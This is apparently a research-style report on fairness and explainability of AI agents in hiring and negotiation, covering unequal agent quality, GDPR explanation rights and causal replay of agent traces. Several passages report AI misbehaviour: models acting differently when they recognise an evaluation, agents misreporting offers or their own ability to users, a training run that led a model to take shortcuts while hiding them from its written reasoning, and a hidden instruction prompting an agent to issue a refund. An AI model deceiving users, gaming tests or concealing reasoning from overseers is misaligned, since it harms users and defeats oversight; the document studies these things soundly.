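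A model's recognition that it is being tested is a problem only if it changes what the model does. The evidence that it can comes from outside demographic fairness. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values bias their answers in a task about bets and donations. When each prompt began with a note saying the prompt was part of an evaluation, the bias fell sharply in almost all the models tested. Something similar could happen in a hiring audit, but this experiment doesn't show that it does. Reasoning can also reduce measured bias without any change in recognition. In an exploratory rerun of two models in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, a gap in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 to 0.009 with reasoning switched on, while the recognition rate stayed a little above 60%.

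For now, showing the model one candidate at a time seems a sensible precaution, and *AgentFairBench* already does this. It is harder with an agent that searches. The warehouse agent would see hundreds of profiles in the replica network, and if many shared a work history under different names, it might well detect the repetition.

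## Whether fairness is owed to the people agents represent

The audits described so far compare people whom an agent judges, but those people may have agents too. Suppose the logistics firm needs managers for two similar depots and would pay each manager up to €60,000 a year. Both finalists would accept €50,000. One has an expensive agent, which negotiates €57,000 for him, and the other has a free one, which negotiates €53,000 for her. The firm's agent followed the same instructions in both negotiations, so a matched-name audit would find nothing wrong with it. The second finalist still earns €4,000 less, and it isn't obvious who, if anyone, has treated her unfairly.

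### Four markets for the same goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides the best evidence that such gaps occur with real goods. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its San Francisco employees and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person's answers shaped the instructions for their own agent. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

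Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, determined which goods people exchanged. Participants learned which market was real, and that the models differed, only after completing a survey.

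| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The price estimates use all 782 deals from the four markets. Each estimate is more than a fifth of the $12 median price, or about an eighth of the $20.05 mean. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Anthropic warns that the estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

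Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku, both near the midpoint of 4. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. This is plausible because a person who gets $38 for a broken bike has no reason to suspect that another agent would have got $65.

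However, the survey can't show whether people failed to notice a loss or didn't mind it. Participants saw their results from all four markets and ranked them. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. They may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars. The sample was also so small that, even if 61% of all such people preferred Opus, a test would detect this less than a fifth of the time.

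The participants were volunteers from one AI company who traded with colleagues in a friendly market. The experiment also tested only the quality of the model, so it provides no evidence on whether agents serve men and women, or speakers of different languages, equally well.

### What a weak agent costs a buyer or a seller

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated a more commercial setting, in which agents negotiated the prices of real cars, electronic devices and properties. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its user's budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. Nine models played both roles against one another, with 50 products and five budgets ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

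To estimate the cost of a weak agent, they treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 cases in which every pairing had reached a deal. These are some of the pairings:

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail | Change in price paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
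| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

Weak agents cost sellers far more than they cost buyers. The last column understates the sellers' losses, because it measures the price they received, not their profit. Suppose an item with a retail price of $100 costs the seller $80. A discount of 6.1% leaves a profit of $13.90, and one of 17.4% leaves $2.60. Shops can usually afford good agents, but many job candidates, who are also sellers, can't.

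Some weak agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5 7B exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. All these models are now old, so the results are better evidence that users with weaker agents lose money than of how much they lose today.

### Gaps between users of the same model

People can get different results from the same model because they instruct it differently. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to write a negotiating strategy for an agent that would buy or sell a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents were bargaining over $4,000. Everybody had the same goal, because bonuses depended on how much of the $4,000 a participant's agents won. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked.

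The personal characteristics of the people the agents represented still explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes, although the agents had no information about them. *Agentic Interactions* (Bronevetsky, 2026), a set of notes on a talk by Imas, reports that gender and personality both mattered, and that the gender gap ran in the opposite direction from the one in negotiations between people. It calls the skill of instructing an agent well "machine fluency". Better models made little difference.

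This seems to contradict Project Deal, where the choice of model affected outcomes and instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. One possible reason is that Claude's interviews produced usable instructions for everyone, whereas participants in the study by Imas and colleagues had to write a whole strategy themselves. If that is right, vendors could narrow the gap cheaply by having agents interview their users.

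The time people can give to a negotiation may matter too. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, using another language model to simulate the user. Payouts were 13.7% higher on average when the user answered the agent's questions and approved the deal than when the agent had only the user's written preferences. A user who kept replying with phrases such as "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing. A candidate who can't look at a phone during a warehouse shift might therefore do worse than one with a desk job.

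There is little field data on agents that negotiate for people. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) cites a randomised field experiment in which a shopping tool that displayed the full price eliminated most of the overcharge from hidden fees. Huang and Xiao simulated a car rental market to find out what happens to everyone else once sellers respond. Half the customers got an assistant, which saved them $13.70 per day while sellers kept their terms fixed and $8.70 after sellers adapted. People without an assistant paid $0.40 more, with a confidence interval from −$0.60 to $1.30.

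In this market, customers without an assistant missed out on a benefit but were not clearly made worse off by others having one. However, the customers were language models, which read the rental terms on 82.5% of days, whereas field tracking of software shoppers found that between 0.1% and 1% opened the licence.

### What makes this inequality new

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish three ways in which people's access to agents can be unequal:

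| Dimension | What it covers | Example among job candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Availability | Whether a person can get an agent and use it, given its price, its languages and their digital skills | No agent works well in one candidate's language |
| Quality | Reasoning, speed, reliability, tools and behavioural tendencies | Only one candidate's agent can search salary data |
| Quantity | How many agents a person can run | One candidate applies for 5 jobs and another for 500 |

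They argue that two features separate this from earlier digital divides. The first is delegation at scale, since a person who runs many agents is in a similar position to someone directing a workforce. The second is direct competition, since one person's agent can bargain against another's. A person with a slow computer in 2005 was at a disadvantage, but didn't have to bargain against a neighbour's faster one.

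The negotiation experiments support the second point. The first is mostly a projection, and Sharp and colleagues note that returns can diminish sharply when the agents are very similar. They also think agents could reduce inequality by giving people help that used to require an expensive expert, such as help with claiming benefits.

### Unequal lawyers and brokers

One objection is that societies already tolerate very unequal lawyers, brokers and financial advisers. The second finalist could have lost €4,000 in 2015 because the first had paid for a negotiation coach. Peyman Shahidi, a researcher quoted by MIT IDE, says that AI agents fill the same role as human intermediaries, who are cheaper than doing the job yourself, know more than you do or have more experience. Sharp and colleagues also raise this comparison and leave open whether agents should be held to a stricter standard.

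One reply is that this tolerance has limits. Many countries provide lawyers for poor defendants in criminal cases, and professional rules set a minimum standard of competence for everyone. The comparison with lawyers therefore supports some kind of minimum for agents when the stakes are high, as with wages or rent, but gives little support for one in low-stakes cases such as buying a second-hand bike.

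Agents also differ from lawyers in scale. A good lawyer has limited hours, but a large company can use its best agent in a million negotiations at once. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to negotiate so often that small advantages could add up to a widening divide.

Companies that sell agents also have an incentive to sell upgrades to both sides of a deal. Lawyers mostly lack this incentive because they generally can't act for both sides of a dispute. In Project Deal, upgrading the seller's agent from Haiku to Opus raised the price by $2.68, and upgrading the buyer's lowered it by $2.45. By these estimates, upgrading both would raise the price by only $0.23. Both sides may need to pay for the better model just to avoid getting a worse price, although they might also complete more deals.

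But the second finalist might have done even worse with no agent, for example by accepting the firm's first offer. Pattison and colleagues consider it an open question whether inequality between agents is more troubling than the inequality that already exists. A fair assessment would have to compare her outcome with both the other finalist's and the one she would have had without an agent.

### Who would be treating her unfairly?

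She might blame the firm. Negotiators don't usually have to make up for the other side's weak representation, but employers sometimes do. In 2023, Germany's Federal Labour Court held that a man's better negotiating did not justify paying him more than a woman who did equal work. On that reasoning, the firm might owe her the difference in pay even though its agent treated both finalists alike. A man paid less than another man would have no such claim.

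The agents themselves could also show restraint. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Anthropic has consulted law firms about how an agent can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other side's interests. *AI帮你讨价还价？* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a September experiment in which Anthropic employees' agents traded books. Agents told to be ruthless did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books their users had ranked lower so that every agent could get one. This made the result more equal, but it left those users with lower-ranked books when they may not have wanted to be generous.

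Her complaint against the vendor depends on why her agent was weaker. A company that openly sells a cheap agent and an expensive one is not clearly unfair to people who buy the cheap one. She would have a better case if she had paid the same price as the other finalist and got worse service because she wrote in Turkish, or if the vendor had switched her to a smaller model without telling her.

The state might also owe fairness to the people agents represent, particularly if people come to need agents to get work or public services. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", under which every citizen is owed access to a good enough agent. It draws on John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which people need whatever their aims in life are. Richer people could still have better agents. A government could supply a public agent or subsidise private ones, but relying on one supplier might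 weaken competition.

### An equal budget for every agent

Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority in a queue. They build on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwrecked people dividing an island's resources by auction, each with the same number of clamshells to bid. The outcome of the agents' auction passes Dworkin's envy test if no user would prefer another user's resources and leftover currency to their own.

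Suppose the two finalists have 100 credits each and their agents bid for extra computing time and access to a salary database.

| | First finalist | Second finalist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of computing time to them | 70 | 40 |
| Value of the database to them | 30 | 60 |
| What they buy | Computing time for 45 | The database for 35 |
| Credits left | 55 | 65 |
| Value of own purchase and credits | 125 | 125 |
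| Value of the other's purchase and credits | 95 | 95 |

Neither envies the other, so the auction is fair by Dworkin's test. But the proposal doesn't auction the agents themselves. The second finalist might not want the other's computing time but still want his agent, which could make better use of the same database. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid better and get more out of what they buy, and that people without agents would need some other mechanism. The auction could divide a shared pool of computing power fairly, but it would not make a salary negotiation between unequal agents fair.

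### What disclosure would have to tell people

If people can't see the gap, an obvious remedy is to tell them how large it is, for example that sellers in a standard test got 13% less with this agent than with the vendor's best one. Customers could then decide whether the upgrade is worth its price, and those who can't afford it could negotiate in person or set a higher minimum. Naming the model would do little, because most people don't know how much money they would lose by using Haiku instead of Opus.

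The agent itself is a poor source for this information. *The Confidence Game* (2026) studies agents that misreport their own ability and divides the loss this causes users into two parts. Users can avoid one part by discounting the reports, provided they know roughly how many agents are capable. The other part is lost to everyone, because the false reports have destroyed the information that users needed. But when more than 73% of agents were capable, users who trusted the reports did better than suspicious users who underestimated that share.

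Agents can also mislead their users about a particular negotiation. Pan and colleagues found that agents misled their users or put unjustified pressure on them in 14.3% of games. One agent reported a $48 offer as $52. Vendors or independent testers would therefore have to measure performance in advance, and users would need access to the messages.

### A group metric for users

Group metrics can still help here if auditors apply them to an agent's users. A suitable measure for someone who is selling, including a job candidate, is the share of the available gain that the agent wins:

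s = (price agreed − seller's minimum) / (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum)

The first finalist's share was 0.7 and the second's was 0.3. If there is no deal, s is 0, so an agent can't improve its average by abandoning difficult negotiations. Parity between two groups of users means that the average s is the same in both.

In a test, the auditor sets both limits and so knows how much the agent could have won. This avoids the missing-outcome problem that makes equalised odds hard to apply in hiring.

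An auditor could translate the same instructions into several languages while keeping the product, the limits and the other side's agent fixed. Any gap beyond chance would then come from how the agent handles the language or from a poor translation. If s has a standard deviation of 0.25, detecting a difference of 0.05 in s, worth €500 in the finalists' negotiations, would take about 390 negotiations per language. A second test could use instructions that members of each group write themselves. This would be closer to what users experience because it would include differences in machine fluency, but it would need hundreds of people in each group.

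Auditors shouldn't measure only the share of the gain. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) points out that an agent can close every deal and still violate its duties to its user, who has given it private information and the authority to make commitments. An auditor should therefore also compare how often agents leak private information or agree to terms without permission. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) separates the value an agent transfers to the other side from the value it destroys through delay or by accepting a deal worse than no deal. This distinction could help a vendor find out why one group does worse.

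Sharp and colleagues propose tracking how agent use varies by income and place, and how much better premium agents perform than free ones. These figures would cover people whom a test of a single product leaves out. For example, a vendor's free agent could win the same share for speakers of every language, yet get each of them €4,000 less than the vendor's premium agent would.

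## Whether a record of an agent's steps explains its decision

Suppose a candidate for the warehouse job asks the logistics firm why its agent rejected her. The firm has saved every search, email and note from the run. It could send her the whole record, pass on the reason the agent wrote down at the time, or try to find out what caused the rejection. These answers may not agree, and the law doesn't treat them as equally good.

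### What she is entitled to know

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One of the regulation's examples is online recruitment without human intervention. When a firm makes such a decision, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It might be enough to say how far different personal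 data would have changed the result. A company that objects on grounds of trade secrecy has to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

A raw trace describes every step in detail, so the firm would probably not meet its duty by sending one to the candidate, although she might want it as evidence.

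Two other rules work differently:

| Rule | When it applies | What the person gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Software alone makes a decision with significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer bases a significant decision on the output of a high-risk system, even if a person makes the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
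| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender refuses credit | The specific principal reasons |

Article 86 covers recruitment, but it depends on the postponed high-risk rules and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The American rule covers lending, and US federal law gives rejected job applicants no general equivalent. The American rule is still a useful model because its official commentary requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered, so a plausible reason that played no part in the refusal would not comply.

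The European right may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making it easier for firms to use automated decisions when entering into contracts, and letting them refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. Under the second change, a firm might refuse to give the trace to a candidate who wanted it for a discrimination lawsuit.

### Which step is the decision?

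All these rights attach to a decision, and the warehouse agent took many steps, from choosing its search terms to sending the rejections.

The Court of Justice faced a simpler version of this problem in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023. A bank had refused a customer a loan because of a score that a German credit agency had calculated. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it, rejecting the agency's argument that only the bank had made a decision. Otherwise the customer could have asked only the bank for an explanation, and the bank didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

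By the same reasoning, the agent's ranking could count as the decision even if a manager at the firm approves the list. If the manager reads every application and often changes the order, the firm has a better argument that a person decided.

The law is less clear about the 280 people whom the agent never contacted. Being left out of one search may not be a significant enough effect, and most will never know it happened. The GDPR generally requires a firm that collects people's data from other sources to tell them within a month, but it makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort.

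Identifying the legal decision also doesn't show what caused it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction, looks up the order, decides to pay a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund only carries out what the agent decided in the previous step. Similarly, the rejection email is probably the least informative part of the candidate's case.

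### A log, a stated reason and a cause

A trace can contribute to three kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | Example | What it tells her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log | The agent opened her email at 10:02, assessed her at 10:04 and rejected her at 10:09 | What happened |
| Stated reason | "Less experience of leading a team than other candidates" | What the agent wrote about its choice |
| Causal account | The agent would have rejected her less often without the email | What made a difference |

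Suppose she had asked in that email to delay any interview by at least two weeks because she was about to give birth. To test whether this mattered, an auditor restores everything the agent had in view just before it assessed her and runs it from that point 100 times. The agent rejects her in 70 of those runs. The auditor then removes the email and repeats the test, and the agent rejects her in 40.

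The email raised the rejection rate from 40% to 70%, a difference of 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 17 to 43). But this doesn't prove that the email caused her rejection, since the agent often rejects her without it. Of the 70 rejections with the email, at most 40 would have happened without it, so at least 30 depended on it. At most 60 could have depended on it, because the agent didn't reject her in only 60 of the 100 runs without it. The chance that her rejection depended on the email is therefore between 43% and 86%, before allowing for sampling error.

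The auditor also needs to know which part of the email mattered. A two-week delay might be a lawful reason to prefer someone else, but her pregnancy would not be. The auditor could keep the delay and change the reason for it from pregnancy to a house move. If rejections fall from 70 to about 40, the delay is not what mattered, but if they stay near 70, it probably is.

This test can mislead if the information appears in more than one place. If the agent had already written "unavailable, baby due" in its notes, it could still read the fact there after the email was removed, and the auditor would underestimate the fact's effect. The auditor would have to start the replay before the agent wrote the note, or remove both the note and the email.

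None of this is in the trace itself. The trace only makes the replay possible, by preserving what the agent had in view.

### Finding the step that mattered

Shah's software automates replays of this kind. It treats a run as a chain of causes and can change an action, a tool's result, the earlier history or the model. It can also let the same model choose again at a given step without changing anything. If the outcome often improves, that step mattered.

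There is a complication, because choosing again at one step also means choosing again at every later step. Suppose the auditor replays the candidate's case from four different points:

| Step from which the agent chooses again | Rejections in 100 replays |
| --- | --- |
| Asking her for documents | 68 |
| Assessing her application | 70 |
| Ranking the 38 candidates | 100 |
| Sending the rejection | 100 |

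The request for documents seems to matter as much as the assessment, but only because a replay from that point includes a new assessment. Shah solves this by picking the last step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference. Here that step is the assessment, because her rejection was settled once the agent had written it.

Two steps may also cause a rejection only in combination. Suppose the agent rejects an applicant only if it both misreads her safety certificate as expired and wrongly concludes from her email that she can't take the job. If it repeats both steps, it makes each mistake independently 30% of the time, so it makes both 9% of the time. In the actual run it made both, which raised the chance of rejection by 91 points, from 9% to 100%. Repeating only one step, with the other mistake left in place, lowers the chance of rejection to 30%, a drop of 70 points.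 Adding the drops for the two steps gives 140 points, which is more than the 91-point increase to be explained.

Shah therefore uses the Shapley value, the same rule for sharing a payoff that SHAP applies to a model's inputs. It averages a step's effect over the cases in which the other mistake is fixed and in which it is open:

(70 + 21) / 2 = 45.5 points for each step

In an artificial test with the same total of 91 points, the software estimated 44 and 45 points for two steps and about zero for a third step that had no effect. So part of the older method transfers. The rule that divided a credit score among a person's income and debts can also divide a rejection among an agent's steps, if someone can rerun the agent.

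*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step with a correction proposed by a language model, then reruns the steps that follow. If the outcome changes, the original step counts as responsible for it. This is closer to what a claimant would want to know, such as whether the agent would have interviewed her if it had read her certificate correctly.

These methods are not nearly ready for use in a tribunal. Shah validated the software only on artificial cases with known causes, and its demonstrations use simulated tools. A replay with the firm's real tools might send the candidate 70 more rejections. Models that run on a provider's servers can also give different answers to identical requests, even on settings meant to remove randomness. A replay therefore estimates what the agent tends to do in that situation and can't reproduce exactly what it did. If the provider has since retired the model, nobody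 can run the replay.

Reading the trace takes much less effort, but people and models may blame the wrong step for a failure. Shah cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best language-model judges identified the responsible step only about 14% of the time, though newer models may do better.

### Feature attribution and checks on the trace

Chaduvula and colleagues compared explanations of predictive models with explanations of agents. For the predictive models, they trained two classifiers to sort job adverts into IT and non-IT, and measured how stable the ranking of influential words was when the input changed slightly. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the order never changed, was 0.86 for a simple model based on word counts and 0.61 for a small neural network. Even between these two predictive models, attribution was much more stable for one than the other. A stable explanation may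 also be unfaithful to the model, because a method can give the same wrong explanation every time.

The agent experiments used runs of an airline customer service agent on 50 tasks and a web browsing agent on 33. A GPT-5 judge read each trace, without knowing whether the agent had succeeded, and marked six kinds of violation, such as choosing the wrong tool. Another was inconsistent state tracking, as when an agent continues to rely on a booking that has changed. The judge found this problem in 53% of the failed airline runs and 19% of the successful ones. The success rate was 37.5% in runs with the problem and 73.5% in runs without it.

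A check like this can point to a specific error. If the warehouse agent confused the candidate's certificate with someone else's, the judge could cite the email that contained the right one. Chaduvula and colleagues tested attribution by training a simple model to predict success from the six labels and applying SHAP to it. They learned which kinds of violation tended to go with failure, but not what had gone wrong in any particular run.

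However, they applied SHAP only to the judge's yes-or-no labels, not to the raw runs. The labels did not preserve the order of events, so SHAP could not have located a failing step. The conclusion that attribution is unsuitable for agents rests more on their argument about what attribution explains than on this experiment. Shah's use of the Shapley value suggests that the problem is what people attribute the outcome to, and that the mathematics can still be used for agents.

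The evidence for the trace checks is also thin. The published percentages imply that the judge found inconsistent tracking in 10 of 19 failed airline runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although another part of the paper counts 22 failures. An exact test of this difference gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is weak evidence because the study tried six checks on each of two sets of tasks. On the browsing tasks, inconsistent tracking was no more common in failed runs, but the agent succeeded only twice, which is too few for a reliable comparison. These results also depend on GPT-5's labels, and Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that a model judge introduces subjectivity and that the results are mainly correlations.

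Their practical proposal doesn't depend on the experiment. They want every explanation to come with the evidence behind it and a sign of how reliable it is. For the candidate, this could be the reason for her rejection, the emails and documents it was based on, and the result of a replay.

### Causes that lie further back

In a larger study, *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 1,351 real agent runs from three benchmarks, mostly about security, to test attribution. The agent did what the user wanted in some runs, and did something unsafe or refused in others. Each run has a label for the main cause of the agent's behaviour. In one example, an instruction stored in the agent's memory later led it to disclose banking records.

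They tested two simple methods, both of which use the probability that a model assigns to the words of the action y. Leave-one-out removes one item c from the record and measures how much the probability falls:

score(c) = log p(y | whole record) − log p(y | record without c)

Chen and colleagues average this over the words in y. The incremental method instead reveals the record one item at a time and measures how much each new item raises the probability. Pooling their results by how far back the labelled cause lay gives these rates for ranking it first:

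| Method | Cause was the item just before the action | Cause was further back | All runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 92% | 30% | 54% |
| Incremental | 45% | 32% | 37% |

Leave-one-out appears to work very well when nothing comes between the cause and the action, but less well when something does. The easy cases also included 117 with little to choose from, because the only items before the action were the system's standing instructions and the user's request. Both methods always chose correctly in those cases.

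Which method worked better also depended on the agent's behaviour. Leave-one-out found the cause of 70% of refusals, while the incremental method found only 15%. When the agent did what the user wanted, the incremental method found the cause in 62% of cases and leave-one-out in 37%. An auditor who doesn't yet know what kind of behaviour they are looking at would not know which method to trust.

The candidate's case would be hard because her email came before dozens of other messages the agent read, and its influence may have passed through a note or a score. Removing only the email, as leave-one-out does, can miss that influence because the later items already contain its effect.

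The labels are also uncertain, because a language model helped to produce them and Chen and colleagues accept that some runs have other plausible explanations. Both methods are deliberately simple, so better ones may surpass 54%. But a firm that used leave-one-out today to tell candidates the main reason for their rejection would often give the wrong reason.

### Explanations that non-experts can read

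Even a correct analysis is not much use to someone who can't understand it. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that turns a long trace into a short explanation for the agent's user. The method breaks the user's goal into requirements. At each step, it records whether the agent behaved as if a requirement was settled and whether the trace contained evidence that it was. A language model then describes the resulting report in ordinary language.

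Comparing behaviour with evidence reveals two kinds of mismatch. If the warehouse agent treated a certificate as valid without opening it, the report would mark this as ungrounded. The report would also show when the agent had missed available evidence, for example by asking the candidate for a certificate she had already sent.

Vineis and colleagues applied the method to 548 traces of agents that answered questions with the help of tools such as web search. They compared it with simply asking the same language model to explain the trace. People checked the results for 32 traces:

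| | Full method | Model asked directly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations judged unfaithful to the trace | 0% | 46% |
| Explanations judged satisfactory overall | 97% | 31% |

The raters still considered 73% of the direct explanations adequately complete. A reader without the trace could easily have trusted an explanation that misdescribed what the agent did.

A model judge was much less critical than people. Of the 23 direct explanations that both rated, people approved of 22% overall and the judge approved of 83%. The judge did better when it could compare an explanation with the structured report, flagging 14 of the 16 explanations that people had called unfaithful. Its leniency without the report is a reason to be careful with Chaduvula and colleagues' results too, although their judge was a different model with a different task.

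Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which wrote the explanations, is a small model, and a stronger one might need less help. The tasks were also factual questions, where requirements are clearer than in recruitment. It would be hard, for example, to get everyone to agree on the requirements for "find a good warehouse manager".

Vineis and colleagues also call an explanation "faithful" if it matches the trace, which is a narrower test than whether it reports what caused the behaviour. If the agent rejected the candidate because she was pregnant but wrote in its notes that she lacked experience, an explanation that repeated the notes could be perfectly faithful in their sense. They point out that their method can explain only what the trace contains.

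The explanations are also for whoever set the agent's goal, which here is the firm. A candidate would need an explanation organised around the requirements she had to meet and the evidence the agent had about her. She would also need to be able to question it, which the study didn't test.

### Whether the agent's written reasons are the real ones

The reasoning that an agent writes down before it acts looks like the most direct answer to the candidate's question.

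Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether a model's written reasoning can be relied on. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average, so a detailed account may still omit what influenced the answer.

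These models are old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. But the design is the same as in the candidate's replay. In both, the tester changes something the agent sees, checks whether its behaviour changes, and only then reads the reasons it gives.

Later in 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that written reasoning was still valuable because overseers can sometimes read an intention to misbehave in it. They also warned that this ability to spot misbehavior could be fragile and asked developers to consider how their training choices affect it.

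Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of how it reached a decision, as an example from Google shows. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways to score well without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

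This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. It is therefore fairly likely that the penalty caused the model in the first run to stop mentioning them. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The same thing could happen with discrimination, though Google didn't test this. Suppose the vendor notices that the recruiting agent's reasoning sometimes mentions pregnancy, and trains the agent not to mention it. The agent might stop using the information, or it might only stop writing about it. A firm that searched the traces for the word "pregnant" would find the same improvement in both cases.

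Stated reasons can also leave out a bias without any such training, as they left out race in Wang and colleagues' triage experiment. So a mention of the candidate's pregnancy in the agent's notes is important evidence against the firm, but its absence is only weak evidence in the firm's favour.

Written reasoning may become harder to rely on. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at controlling its written reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet. The UK AI Security Institute has tracked the properties that make it possible to catch an agent doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

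### Are agents harder to explain than scores?

Agents are arguably easier to explain than predictive models. A credit model's file contains numbers and a result, while an agent's trace may show which documents it opened, what it searched for and what it wrote to people. The trace can rule out some explanations. If a hiring agent never opened a candidate's email, and no other tool passed on its contents, the email can't have caused the rejection. The trace can also show that the agent rejected her before her certificate arrived.

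Many predictive models were also hard to explain in practice. Vendors kept them secret, and the instability of Chaduvula and colleagues' neural network shows that attribution could be unreliable even with full access to the model.

On the other hand, it is harder to establish what caused an agent's decision than what caused a typical scoring model's. A scoring model has a fixed list of inputs and always gives the same output for the same inputs. A lender can change an applicant's income, run the model again and see exactly how the score changes. Testing each of 20 inputs this way takes 20 extra calculations. An agent's output can vary between runs, so each test has to be repeated. If the agent has 20 emails and documents in view, removing each in turn and replaying the case 100 times takes 2,000 runs, plus 100 with everything in place. Doing this for all 32 rejected candidates would take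 67,200 runs and would still miss items that mattered only in combination.

Readable reasons can also make matters worse, because a candidate who reads a fluent paragraph about her insufficient experience may believe it and give up a good claim. If she had received a list of numerical weights instead, she would have known that she needed help to interpret it.

Agents seem easier to explain than scores when someone asks what happened, but harder when they ask why. The Court's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* emphasises why a decision was made. A lender might tell a customer that an extra €200 of monthly income would have led to approval. The closest equivalent for the warehouse agent is that it would have rejected the candidate about 40 times in 100 without her email, instead of 70. No court has said whether such a probability is meaningful information about the logic involved. It would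 at least give her something to challenge, which the agent's own remark about her experience might not.

The firm could make its agent easier to explain by restricting it. For example, the agent could enter each candidate's qualifications into a fixed form, and a simple scoring rule could rank the candidates from those forms. The rule would be as easy to explain as a traditional score, and the auditor could focus on checking whether the agent had filled in the forms correctly. But anything the form left out could not affect the ranking, and the agent's search and messages would still need to be explained separately.

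### What full records cost in privacy

To allow replay, a record has to include all the information the agent had. In the warehouse search, this could mean 340 profiles, 38 sets of documents, references from former employers and one candidate's news that she is about to give birth. The GDPR requires firms to keep no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than they need it. Information about a pregnancy also gets the GDPR's stronger protection for health data.

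Keeping only her part of the record wouldn't solve this, because the agent ranked her against 37 other people and a replay needs their applications too. Her right to a copy of her data doesn't override their rights, so the firm may have to remove names and details before she sees the result. An independent auditor could run the replay on the full record and give her only the findings.

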